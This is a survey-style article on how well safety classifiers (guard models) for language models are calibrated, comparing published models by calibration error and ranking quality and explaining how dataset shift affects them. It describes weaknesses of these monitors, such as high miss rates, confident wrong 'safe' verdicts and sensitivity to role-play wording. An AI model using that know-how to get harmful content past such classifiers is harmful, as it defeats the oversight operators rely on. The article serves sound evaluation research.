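# Calibration of safety classifiers for language models, and the effect of tuning on in-domain or general data

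## Safety classifiers, confidence scores and calibration error

Safety classifiers for language models are programs that estimate whether a chatbot's input or output breaks a content policy. They run separately from the chatbot, so an operator can block a request before the chatbot answers it, or an answer before the user reads it. Many recent classifiers are language models that developers have tuned on examples labelled safe or unsafe, and researchers call these guard models. Well-known families include Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, WildGuard from the Allen Institute for AI and Qwen3Guard from Alibaba's Qwen team.

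A guard model labels a text as safe or unsafe based on a probability. Calibration is how closely these probabilities match actual frequencies. Of the texts that a calibrated model scores as 80% likely to be unsafe, about 80% are unsafe. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, observe that work on guard models has focused on the labels and largely neglected the probabilities, which can be far off even when most of the labels are right. The size of the error depends partly on the data that developers use to tune the model and the data they use to correct its scores afterwards. Either dataset can come from the domain in which the model will be used or from a broader pool.

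### What a guard model reads and returns

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a guard model whose format many later ones share. Its input has four parts: a set of guidelines, an instruction that names the speaker to judge, the conversation, and a description of the output format. The guidelines consist of numbered categories of harm, with a plain description of what is safe and unsafe under each. The model answers "safe" or "unsafe". If the answer is "unsafe", a second line lists the codes of the violated categories.

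The speaker named in a guard model's instruction determines its task. In prompt classification, the guard model judges the user's prompt X alone and estimates p(unsafe | X). In response classification, it judges the chatbot's response R with the prompt as context and estimates p(unsafe | X, R). In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America and the chatbot recommends stealing one from a zoo. The question is safe, but the answer is unsafe under the category of criminal planning. Conversely, when a chatbot refuses a harmful request, the guard model should mark the prompt unsafe and the response safe. *SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) writes both tasks as a single function, with an empty response for prompt classification.

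When a model uses the same weights to classify prompts and responses, the prompt can affect the response's score. Liu and colleagues took 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts, replaced every response with a harmless blank space, and had three generations of Llama Guard classify that response. The original Llama Guard gave "safe" an average probability of 62% after safe prompts and 29% after unsafe ones. For Llama Guard 3, the figures were 63% and 16%. Response scores may therefore partly reflect the safety of the prompt, which is a good reason to measure calibration separately for the two tasks.

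In *ShieldGemma*, Google's ShieldGemma Team (2024) gives the model one principle at a time, such as a ban on hate speech, rather than the whole policy, and trains it to answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a text violates that principle. The overall score is the highest probability across all types of harm, which can be lower than the probability that the text breaks at least one rule. If a text has a 40% chance of being harassment and a 40% chance of being hate speech, the chance that it is at least one of them is between 40% and 80%, depending on how much the two overlap.

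### Reading a probability from the verdict token

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every entry in its vocabulary, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. In a guard model the token of interest is the verdict token, the word that carries the label. Liu and colleagues take the logits of the two label words, discard the rest of the vocabulary and renormalise:

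$$p(\text{unsafe} \mid X, R) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{safe}}} + e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}$$

Here $z_{\text{unsafe}}$ and $z_{\text{safe}}$ are the logits of the two words. Suppose a guard model puts 60% of its probability on "unsafe", 20% on "safe" and the remaining 20% on everything else. Renormalising over the two words gives an "unsafe" score of 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. A gap of 1.1 in favour of "unsafe" gives 75%, a gap of 3 gives 95%, and a gap of 5 gives 99.3%.

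Renormalising discards the total probability that the model gave to the two label words. A model with 6% on "unsafe", 2% on "safe" and 92% on other words would also get a score of 75%. Tuning on answers that begin with a label word should make this rare. Inan and colleagues saw an extreme case with Llama2-7b, the language model from which they built Llama Guard. Without safety tuning, it produced only malformed output instead of a verdict.

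The label words differ from model to model. Some guard models use "safe" and "unsafe", others "harmful" and "unharmful" or "yes" and "no", and an evaluator has to find the right pair for each. The formula can differ too. The one that the ShieldGemma Team use has two adjustable constants:

$$p(\text{violation}) = \frac{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + \alpha}{e^{LL(\text{Yes})/T} + e^{LL(\text{No})/T} + 2\alpha}$$

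LL is the log likelihood of each word, T sharpens or flattens the result, and α pulls it towards one half. With T = 1 and α = 0, which the team used for its published benchmark results, the formula gives the same result as the earlier calculation. Raising α to 0.1 would lower the 75% in the earlier example to 70%. Two evaluators who use different values of T or α could therefore report different calibration for the same model weights.

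A third label makes a classifier's confidence score even more ambiguous. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a model that labels texts safe, controversial or unsafe, where controversial means that the text's status depends on the context or on whose policy applies. For benchmarks with two labels, the report gives results in a strict mode, which counts controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts them as safe. Suppose the model puts 40% on safe, 30% on controversial and 30% on unsafe. Applying the strict mode to these probabilities gives a 60% chance that the text is unsafe, and applying the loose mode gives 30%. Ignoring the controversial label and renormalising over the other two gives 43%.

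Some guard models have no verdict token. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) describes ResponseGuard, which condenses the request, the response and any image into one vector and passes it through a small trained layer that returns a probability of harm. Calibration means the same thing for this kind of model. It is harder to apply to commercial moderation services. Liu and colleagues left them out of their study because outsiders cannot simply interpret their scores as probabilities. Microsoft's Azure service, at the time of the *Llama Guard* comparison, returned a severity grade from 0 to 6.

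Deployed systems use a safety classifier's confidence score as well as its label to decide how to handle a text. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UniGuard*, describe guard models as routers that block some texts automatically, pass others and defer the rest. A harmful text that the model confidently labels safe passes without review, and correct verdicts with too little confidence add unnecessary work to the review queue. In a baseline that Lee and colleagues tested, a small guard model handles most texts and a larger one takes over when the entropy of the small model's verdict exceeds 0.5 bits, which corresponds to a confidence below about 89%. A small model with 95% confidence in nearly every verdict would rarely trigger the larger one, however often it was wrong. Operators also need a probability to set a blocking threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake is, and the ShieldGemma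 Team criticize some earlier tools for returning only a yes or a no.

### Calibration and discrimination

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that studies of guard models have adopted. Among 100 predictions that a calibrated classifier makes with a confidence of 0.8, one should expect 80 to be correct. Perfect calibration requires this at every level of confidence:

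$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p \in [0, 1]$$

$\hat{Y}$ is the predicted label, $Y$ is the true label, and $\hat{P}$ is the confidence, which is the probability the classifier assigns to $\hat{Y}$. With two labels and a threshold of one half, confidence is the larger of p(unsafe) and 1 − p(unsafe), so it never falls below 0.5. If the classifier assigns a text a 3% probability of being unsafe, it predicts "safe" with 97% confidence.

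The probability in this definition is taken over a population of texts, so the same guard model can be well calibrated on one stream of traffic and badly calibrated on another. It makes little sense to call a model calibrated without specifying the texts. Whether a prediction is "correct" also depends on the safety policy and how annotators applied it, and public datasets follow different policies.

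Discrimination is separate from calibration. It measures how well the scores rank unsafe texts above safe ones, whatever their numerical values. For example, a guard model might give 50 unsafe texts a score of 0.99 each and 50 safe texts a score of 0.85 each. Its ranking is perfect, and a threshold of 0.9 would separate the two groups. But its scores are poorly calibrated. If the model were calibrated, about 85% of the texts scored 0.85 would be unsafe, but none of them are. At the usual threshold of 0.5, it labels all 100 texts unsafe.

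A classifier can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless as a filter. If 10% of texts are unsafe, a classifier that gives every text a 0.10 probability of being unsafe is perfectly calibrated, because it is 90% confident in "safe" and right 90% of the time. But it cannot separate safe texts from unsafe ones, since they all get the same score. Miscalibration is easier to fix than poor ranking, because rescaling can correct the scores but cannot add missing information about which texts are more likely to be unsafe.

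### Expected calibration error

Confidence is a continuous quantity, and a finite test set will rarely hold many predictions at exactly 0.83. Evaluators therefore sort the predictions into bins, usually of equal width, and compare averages within each. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the weighted mean of the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \, \big| \text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m) \big|$$

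M is the number of bins, n is the total number of predictions, and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin m. For each bin, acc is the share of correct predictions and conf is the mean confidence. An ECE of zero means that mean confidence equals accuracy in every bin.

For example, 100 predictions might fall into two bins. The upper bin has 80 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.97, and 68 of them are right. The lower bin has 20 predictions with a mean confidence of 0.70, and 15 of them are right.

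| Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.97 | 68/80 = 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.096 |
| 20 | 0.70 | 15/20 = 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.010 |

The contributions add up to 0.106, an ECE of 10.6%. Liu and colleagues treat values above 10% as poor calibration, so this classifier would narrowly count as poorly calibrated. It is overconfident in the upper bin and slightly underconfident in the lower one, and the absolute value in the formula keeps the two errors from cancelling. Comparing only the overall mean confidence (91.6%) with the overall accuracy (83%) would understate the problem, giving a gap of 8.6 points. The classifier with perfect ranking and scores of 0.99 and 0.85 has an ECE of 43%, because half its predictions have a gap of 0.01 and the other half a gap of 0.85.

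On a test set of prompts from WildGuardMix, a large collection of labelled safety examples, Liu and colleagues found that most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had confidences between 90% and 100%. Because ECE weights each bin by the number of predictions in it, the ECE of models like these mostly reflects the top bin. ECE has other flaws too, such as its dependence on how the evaluator draws the bins.

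A reliability diagram shows the same comparison bin by bin, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. Each bin has a bar, and a diagonal line marks perfect calibration. A bar that ends below the diagonal indicates overconfidence, and one that rises above it indicates underconfidence. In the worked example, the bar near 0.97 would reach only 0.85, and the bar at 0.70 would reach 0.75. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bar represents, so Guo and colleagues print a histogram of confidences alongside it. Their best-known pair of diagrams compares two image classifiers on the same task. The bars follow the diagonal closely for a small network of an older design but are well below it for a much deeper and more accurate network.

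Their explanation for that difference is relevant to guard models because developers commonly tune these with the same kind of loss function. The loss falls as the model assigns a higher probability to the correct label. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower the loss by becoming more confident about them, but that extra confidence may not be justified on new examples. Improving the accuracy of the labels can therefore conflict with improving the probabilities. In one training run that Guo and colleagues followed, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the probabilities got worse.

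Among published guard models, too, the one that ranks texts best is not always the best calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 guard models on datasets that were not used to tune its own model, LLaDA-Guard. It measured discrimination by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which depends only on the order of the scores. The largest Qwen3Guard, with 8 billion parameters, had the best average AUPRC, 94.06 out of 100, and an average ECE of 13.84%. LLaDA-Guard had a slightly lower AUPRC, 92.66, but an ECE of only 8.75%. The ECE averages include an additional set of harmless prompts on which Qwen3Guard has a large error. Without that set, the ECEs are 12.2% for Qwen3Guard and 7.7% for LLaDA-Guard, so LLaDA-Guard is still better calibrated.

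Choosing a scoring method by ECE alone can favor one that separates right from wrong outputs less well. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026), a study outside content safety, compares ways of scoring a language model's output before a system acts on it. One method tied for the lowest ECE, at 7%, but its resolution, a measure of discrimination, was less than half that of a method with an ECE of 22%.

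### Tuning data, calibration sets and general data

Developers can change a guard model's calibration by tuning the model or by fitting a correction afterwards. Tuning uses labelled examples, called the tuning data, to change the model's weights. It can alter how the model ranks texts, which labels it assigns, and how confident it is. Fitting a correction leaves the weights fixed. The developer compares the model's scores with the labels in a further set of examples, called the calibration set, and fits a small function that maps raw scores to better-calibrated ones. The most common version, temperature scaling, divides the logits by one fitted number, which changes the confidence but never the predicted label.

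In both places the developer can choose in-domain data, which must match the material the classifier will be judged on in source, policy and kind of text. The ShieldGemma Team, for instance, point out that a widely used moderation dataset from OpenAI consists of web text that resembles neither a user's prompt nor a chatbot's answer, so it can present a guard model with familiar harms in an unfamiliar style. Whether a set of texts is in-domain also depends on which other set it is compared with. For a guard model tuned on WildGuardMix, that collection's own test split is in-domain, but customer messages at a bank are not.

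The data used to tune a classifier and the data used to fit a calibration correction can be chosen separately. Inan and colleagues tuned Llama Guard further on in-domain data and applied no calibration correction. They used ToxicChat, a dataset of real conversations between users and a chatbot, for both tuning and testing. They measured only AUPRC, so the experiment tests discrimination but not calibration. Liu and colleagues did not change the weights of the nine guard models they studied. They fitted a temperature for each model on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the other datasets, so the calibration data was out-of-domain for nearly every test. Guo and colleagues instead assume that the examples for fitting and testing come from the same distribution.

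Some projects combine new tuning data with temperature scaling. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a safety classifier for Polish, uses synthetic tuning examples in the style of the target texts and a separate temperature for each category of harm. It opens with the question of whether a small model's poor results outside its domain come from discrimination, calibration or the distribution of the data. The same question is worth asking about any claim that in-domain data helped, because new tuning data may improve the ranking but leave the confidence no better or even worse. A temperature can correct only the confidence.

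"General data" has two meanings in this literature. One is a broad mixture of safety-labeled prompts and responses from many sources and categories of harm. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025) trains on two popular mixtures, WildGuardMix and Aegis 2.0, whose categories differ but overlap in areas such as hate speech, cybersecurity and misinformation. Lek and colleagues tuned LLaDA-Guard on 40,000 examples from the same two mixtures, about 70% of them from Aegis 2.0. The Qwen Team assembled a mixture of more than 1.19 million examples, some human-annotated and some synthetic.

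The other meaning is ordinary instruction data, such as requests to summarise an article or fix a piece of code, paired with good answers but no safety labels. Guard models often inherit the effects of such data from the models they are built on. ShieldGemma began as an instruction-tuned Gemma 2, Qwen3Guard as an instruction-tuned Qwen3 and LLaDA-Guard as LLaDA-8B-Instruct. A model can learn from instruction data to follow a policy written into its input and to answer in the required format, but it cannot learn how often a given kind of text is unsafe, because the data has no safety labels. For the same reason, the data cannot serve as a calibration set for a guard model.

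Comparing in-domain data with a safety mixture therefore tests how well safety labels carry over from one policy and style of text to another, while comparing it with instruction data tests what safety labels add. The first comparison depends on more than the breadth of the mixture. In preliminary experiments, the Qwen Team found that changing the ratio of safe to unsafe examples in the tuning data was enough to move borderline texts from one label to the other, so two mixtures that cover the same harms can produce guard models that assign different probabilities.

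## Calibration of published guard models on public benchmarks

Two studies have compared the calibration of many guard models on the same public datasets. Liu and colleagues published the first, which covered nine models, in October 2024. Lek and colleagues published the second, which covered 13, in September 2026 in the paper that introduced LLaDA-Guard. Several smaller studies from 2025 and 2026 cover some of the same models, and a few of their figures are hard to reconcile with those of the two larger studies.

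### Nine guard models in 2024

Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models. Six classify both prompts and responses: the first three generations of Llama Guard, WildGuard, and the defensive and permissive versions of NVIDIA's Aegis-Guard. The other three classify only responses. They are MD-Judge and two classifiers from HarmBench, a benchmark for testing whether attacks can draw harmful output from a chatbot. The team left out ShieldGemma because it checks one policy at a time, which fits poorly with public datasets that follow other policies.

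The main results cover seven datasets of prompts and four of responses. The datasets use different harm categories, so the team reduced every label to safe or unsafe. To compute ECE, the team divided the confidence range from 0 to 1 into 15 bins of equal width. Only the top eight bins can hold predictions, because confidence is never below 0.5. The highest bin runs from about 0.93 to 1.

The table gives each model's average ECE in per cent. The averages in the middle column were recalculated from the published figures, excluding two prompt datasets that contain no safe prompts.

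| Guard model | Prompts, all seven datasets | Prompts, five mixed datasets | Responses, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5 | 19.7 | 22.7 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9 | 20.7 | 23.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1 | 19.2 | 24.0 |
| Aegis-Guard Defensive | 22.7 | 19.7 | 26.1 |
| Aegis-Guard Permissive | 22.0 | 15.5 | 19.4 |
| WildGuard | 14.4 | 18.1 | 18.8 |
| HarmBench-Llama | – | – | 28.0 |
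| HarmBench-Mistral | – | – | 17.8 |
| MD-Judge | – | – | 11.4 |

WildGuard has the lowest average calibration error for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge has the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. Every average is above the study's 10% threshold for poor calibration.

The ranking for prompts is fragile because each dataset counts equally in the average, so a set of 100 prompts weighs as much as one of 2,853. The two sets with only unsafe prompts total just 339 prompts, and they favor any guard that readily labels prompts "unsafe". Without them, Aegis-Guard Permissive has the lowest error and the other five models are within three percentage points of one another. Llama Guard's apparent improvement over three generations, from 28.5% to 16.1%, also disappears. On responses, its error rises slightly over the three generations.

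### Overconfidence and missed harm

The best-known finding of the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues is that guard models tend to be overconfident. They found overconfidence in Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2, Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and the two HarmBench classifiers. The scores of Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard mostly lie above 90%.

When nearly all of a model's scores are this high, its calibration error depends mostly on its error rate. A guard with about 97% confidence in every verdict is calibrated only if about 97% of its verdicts are right. If 80% are right, its ECE is about 17%. The scores also give little information about which verdicts to doubt, although small differences within the range of 95% to 99.9% may still help rank them.

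The paper lists three exceptions to the pattern: MD-Judge and the two Aegis-Guard models. Aegis-Guard Permissive is a less clear exception, because the main text describes a mild lean towards high confidence while the appendix lists the model as not overconfident. Avoiding overconfidence did not make the Aegis-Guard models well calibrated. Their average ECEs on prompts are 22.0% and 22.7%, worse than that of the overconfident WildGuard. Underconfidence also counts as calibration error: a classifier that is right 90% of the time when its confidence is 70% has an error of 20 points. Only MD-Judge combined more moderate scores with a comparatively low ECE.

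For the three generations of Llama Guard, the study also reports the false-negative rate, which is the share of unsafe texts labeled safe, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe texts labeled unsafe. Nine of the datasets contain both kinds of text, and the false-negative rate was higher than the false-positive rate in 26 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. Averaged over the nine datasets, the original Llama Guard missed 46% of unsafe texts, Llama Guard 2 missed 35% and Llama Guard 3 missed 32%, while all three wrongly flagged 8% or 9% of safe texts.

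This lean toward "safe" makes a confident "safe" verdict less trustworthy than a confident "unsafe" one. The WildGuardMix test set has 971 safe prompts and 754 unsafe ones. At the error rates that Liu and colleagues report, Llama Guard 3 labels about 1,191 of these prompts safe and 534 unsafe. About 22% of the "safe" verdicts are wrong, compared with 8% of the "unsafe" ones. ECE does not show this difference because it pools the two kinds of verdict. An operator who accepts confident "safe" verdicts without review would see a higher rate of mistakes than the overall error suggests.

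All nine models date from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced several of them.

### Thirteen guard models in 2026

Lek and colleagues compared LLaDA-Guard with 12 other models, including Llama Guard 4, three sizes of Qwen3Guard, and the ShieldGemma models that the 2024 study left out. LLaDA-Guard's score is based on how well it can reconstruct a text under the assumption that the text is safe and under the assumption that it is unsafe, rather than on a verdict token. The team ran every other model with its official prompt template and recommended settings.

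The comparison uses three datasets of prompts, three of responses, and PHTest, a collection of harmless prompts that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a mosquito. LLaDA-Guard was not tuned on any of the seven, but outsiders cannot confirm the same for every competing model because some of the companies' tuning data is not public.

The table lists the models in order of average ECE. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability of "unsafe" and the true label (1 for unsafe, 0 for safe). It reflects both calibration and discrimination. All values are multiplied by 100. Lower is better for ECE and the Brier score, and higher is better for AUPRC, which the team averaged over the six datasets that contain unsafe texts.

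| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75 | 8.45 | 92.66 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51 | 9.84 | 87.34 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91 | 10.37 | 92.73 |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 11.81 | 10.81 | 90.59 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 11.90 | 11.85 | 87.68 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 12.63 | 10.40 | 90.58 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74 | 12.65 | 84.05 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 11.29 | 94.06 |
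| Qwen3Guard 4B | 14.21 | 11.77 | 94.04 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 16.05 | 16.60 | 71.83 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 16.61 | 13.64 | 92.67 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.79 | 18.26 | 77.25 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.77 | 20.71 | 81.41 |

Only LLaDA-Guard and Llama Guard 3 have an average ECE below 10%. LLaDA-Guard's average is only 0.76 points lower, and its own developers ran the comparison. It had a lower ECE than Llama Guard 3 on five of the seven datasets and a higher one on the other two. PHTest also has a large effect on the averages. Without it, LLaDA-Guard still ranks first, but WildGuard moves ahead of Llama Guard 3 (8.8% against 9.8%). The smaller Granite Guardian, an IBM model that wrongly flagged 72% of the PHTest prompts, improves from 25.8% to 19.2%.

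The errors are mostly lower than in the 2024 study, but this is poor evidence that guard models have improved. Llama Guard 3 appears in both studies with unchanged weights, and its average errors in the 2024 study were 16.1% for prompts and 24.0% for responses.

### Good ranking with middling calibration

AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe texts that the model flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging raises recall but usually lowers precision. The curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it is 1 if every unsafe text scores above every safe one.

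Suppose a guard scores five texts, and from the highest score to the lowest they are unsafe, unsafe, safe, unsafe and safe. When the threshold is just low enough to catch the first unsafe text, precision is 1/1. For the second it is 2/2, and for the third it is 3/4, because the guard has also flagged a safe text. A common way to compute AUPRC is to average these three values, which gives 0.92. Only the order of the scores matters, so AUPRC does not measure calibration. A random ranking has an AUPRC of about the share of unsafe texts in the dataset, which is 13% in the ToxicChat test set and 44% in XSTest. The same AUPRC is therefore a larger improvement over a random ranking on ToxicChat than on XSTest.

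Qwen3Guard's 8B and 4B models rank first and second by AUPRC, but only eighth and ninth by ECE. Llama Guard 3 ranks ninth by AUPRC and second by ECE. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between the two measures is about 0.3, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

On ToxicChat, Qwen3Guard 8B ranks texts well but assigns poor probabilities. Its AUPRC is 89.8, higher than LLaDA-Guard's 84.5. But when Lek and colleagues applied the usual threshold of 0.5, Qwen3Guard's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 68.9 and LLaDA-Guard's was 77.6, so 0.5 is the wrong threshold for Qwen3Guard on this benchmark.

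Part of the reason may be that the team ran Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which it chose because that mode performed best overall. Strict mode counts "controversial" texts as unsafe, so it flags more borderline cases. The 8B model wrongly flagged about 20% of the harmless PHTest prompts, compared with 5% for Llama Guard 3. Qwen3Guard's ECE of 13.84% therefore applies to strict mode, and loose mode could give a different figure.

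Overconfidence persists in the newer models. Lek and colleagues measured the share of texts that each guard misclassified with over 90% confidence, and found it substantially higher for Qwen3Guard than for LLaDA-Guard. They also report the negative log-likelihood, which penalizes each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. The penalty is 0.05 if that probability was 95%, 0.69 if 50%, and 4.6 if 1%. Twelve of the models average between 0.33 and 0.64. Llama Guard 4 averages 1.69, much worse than the 0.69 that a guard would get by answering 50% every time. An average this high suggests that a minority of its verdicts were wrong but made with almost total certainty. Its ECE of 12.74% does not reflect this, because ECE is almost the same whether a wrong verdict has 99% or 99.9999% confidence.

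### Calibration and model size

A larger model could be better or worse calibrated than a smaller one. It usually makes fewer mistakes, which narrows the gap between confidence and accuracy if confidence is already near its maximum. However, Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger image classifiers were more accurate but also more overconfident.

Calibration improves with size in the Qwen3Guard family. Average ECE falls from 16.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 14.2% at 4 billion and 13.8% at 8 billion. The gain is modest for a thirteenfold increase in size, and most of it comes between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The 8-billion model still has a higher average ECE than seven other models in the table, most of them about the same size.

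ShieldGemma's ECE drops from 19.8% at 2 billion parameters to 11.9% at 9 billion, then rises to 16.1% at 27 billion, so it does not follow the same pattern. The largest ShieldGemma also has the lowest AUPRC of all 13 models. It passed 98% of the harmless PHTest prompts, but its F1 score on the mixed datasets was only 35.7, which suggests that it seldom answers "unsafe". Tripling a model's size is unlikely to do this much damage to how well it ranks examples, so the prompt format or the method of extracting scores may be partly responsible.

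Other pairs in the table are less informative because the models differ in more than size. Granite Guardian improves from 25.8% to 11.8% between 2 and 5 billion parameters, and Llama Guard worsens from 9.5% to 12.7% between 8 and 12 billion, but in both cases the larger model is also a later release.

*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) provides a cleaner test. It measured three model families, each at two sizes from the same release. The only dataset was BeaverTails, which consists of chatbot responses with human safety labels.

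| Family | Smaller model | ECE (%) | Larger model | ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1B | 28.3 | 8B | 25.6 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 | 2B | 4.7 | 8B | 8.7 |
| ShieldGemma | 2B | 48.3 | 9B | 48.3 |

The larger Llama Guard is slightly better calibrated than the smaller one, the larger Granite Guardian is slightly worse, and the two ShieldGemma models are equally poorly calibrated. Calibration varies far more between families than within them. ShieldGemma labels about 48% of these responses correctly at both sizes, which is no better than chance, so its ECE of 48% implies a mean confidence of around 96%.

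These figures also depend on the set-up. On the same dataset, Lek and colleagues measured an ECE of 21% for ShieldGemma 9B, while Pinneri and Louizos measured 48%. For the small Granite Guardian, the figures were 18% and 5% respectively. Both gaps are much larger than any difference Pinneri and Louizos found between model sizes within a family. A guard's size is a poor guide to its calibration, though a bigger guard may well classify texts better.

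### Other measurements of recent guards

Smaller comparisons from 2026 agree with some of these results and conflict with others. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested four guards on the same sets of items, about half of them harmful, and found average ECEs of 7.6% for Aegis-Guard, 9.2% for WildGuard, 15.5% for Llama Guard 3 and 17.8% for ShieldGemma 9B. Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless ones, so it leaned towards "safe", much as in the 2024 study.

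The results for the smallest Qwen3Guard are harder to reconcile. Pham and colleagues measured an average ECE of 6.5% across eight prompt and response benchmarks, with values between 2% and 9%, whereas Lek and colleagues measured an average of 16.6%. The choice of datasets cannot explain the gap, because the two teams got 4.5% and 28.8% on the same dataset, OpenAI's moderation dataset. Their F1 scores on it were 79 and 66, so the model's verdicts differed as well as its confidence. The most likely cause is that the teams reduced the model's three labels to two in different ways.

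Calibration errors were much larger when Pham and colleagues tested guards on less familiar material, namely records of an AI agent's actions and texts to judge against a policy supplied with the input. All six public guards they tested, including those built for agents or custom policies, had an ECE above 30% on at least one of three such benchmarks. Llama Guard 3 was above 30% on all three. The team also tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 as classifiers, but could not compute an ECE for either because their interfaces did not return token probabilities.

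Neither of the two large comparisons includes gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight guard from OpenAI. *ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests its 20-billion-parameter version, but on forecasting whether a chatbot's response will be unsafe from its first ten tokens. The paper samples 16 continuations of each truncated response and treats the share that are unsafe as the correct probability. Over nine combinations of chatbot and dataset, the average ECE was 23% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 19% for Qwen3Guard and 32% for Llama Guard 3. These figures are not comparable with the errors on complete texts, because the guards' developers did not tune them to forecast the rest of a response.

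*CorrectGuard* (2026) considers an operator who can see a guard's verdicts but not its scores. If the operator treats every verdict as 100% certain, the ECE equals the error rate. In the paper's tests, the error rate was 31% for gpt-oss-safeguard, 32% for Qwen3Guard 8B and 42% for a 2-billion-parameter Granite Guardian.

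## How differences between datasets change calibration error

An average ECE over several datasets can hide large differences between them. In the 2024 study by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard had an ECE of 4.4% on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of 100 handwritten harmful prompts, and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. Both tests used the same weights, so most of the gap must come from the texts and their labels.

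A dataset is a sample of pairs, each consisting of a text X and its label Y. Heiser, Allikivi and Kull (2021), in *Shift Happens*, define dataset shift as any change in the joint probability of X and Y. They sort shifts by which part of that probability changes:

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| New kinds of text (covariate shift) | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | A guard tuned on chatbot prompts judges web posts |
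| New share of unsafe items (prior probability shift, or label shift) | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | A guard moves from a half-unsafe benchmark to mostly harmless traffic |
| New definition of "unsafe" (concept shift) | $P(Y \mid X)$ | $P(X)$ | An operator starts to ban medical advice |

A new source of responses, such as a different chatbot, is a practical change that usually combines several of these.

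### New kinds of text

Under pure covariate shift, the correct probability for each text stays the same, so a classifier that gave every text its exact probability would stay calibrated on any mixture of texts. Real classifiers match the observed frequencies only on average, and errors on one kind of text can offset errors on another.

Suppose a safety classifier assigns 90% confidence to all its verdicts, and is right on 98% of plainly worded requests and 66% of role-play requests. If three quarters of the requests are plainly worded, its accuracy is 90% and it looks perfectly calibrated. If three quarters are role-play, its accuracy falls to 74%, 16 points below its confidence, even though no confidence score has changed.

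Guards react to wording. Pinneri and Louizos scored paraphrases of the same response and found that the scores varied, more so for smaller guards than for larger ones. A faithful paraphrase has the same correct label as the original, so a large difference in score is a mistake. Lek and colleagues used harmless prompts containing words typical of prompt injection (attempts to override a model's instructions). Granite Guardian wrongly flagged 2% of the prompts with one such word and 11% of those with three. Several guards also did worse when harmless filler made the text longer and the decisive words came early. A change in format, such as to records of an AI agent's actions, is a more extreme case of the same problem.

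### A new share of unsafe items

The share of unsafe prompts in the datasets that Liu and colleagues used ranges from 13% in ToxicChat to 100% in SimpleSafetyTests. If only this share changes, there is an exact correction. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a text is unsafe are the product of two factors:

$$\frac{P(\text{unsafe} \mid X)}{P(\text{safe} \mid X)} = \frac{P(X \mid \text{unsafe})}{P(X \mid \text{safe})} \times \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

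Here π is the share of unsafe items. The first factor on the right measures how much more typical the text is of unsafe items than of safe ones, and it does not depend on the share. If the share changes from π to π′, only the second factor changes. A calibrated score s therefore becomes s′, where

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

A guard calibrated on data where half the items are unsafe might give an item a score of 0.80, which corresponds to odds of 0.80/0.20 = 4. The odds that any item is unsafe are 1 in that data, but 0.05/0.95, or 1/19, in new data where 5% of items are unsafe. Multiplying the item's odds by the ratio of new to old odds gives 4/19, or about 0.21, so the corrected score is 0.21/1.21, or about 0.17.

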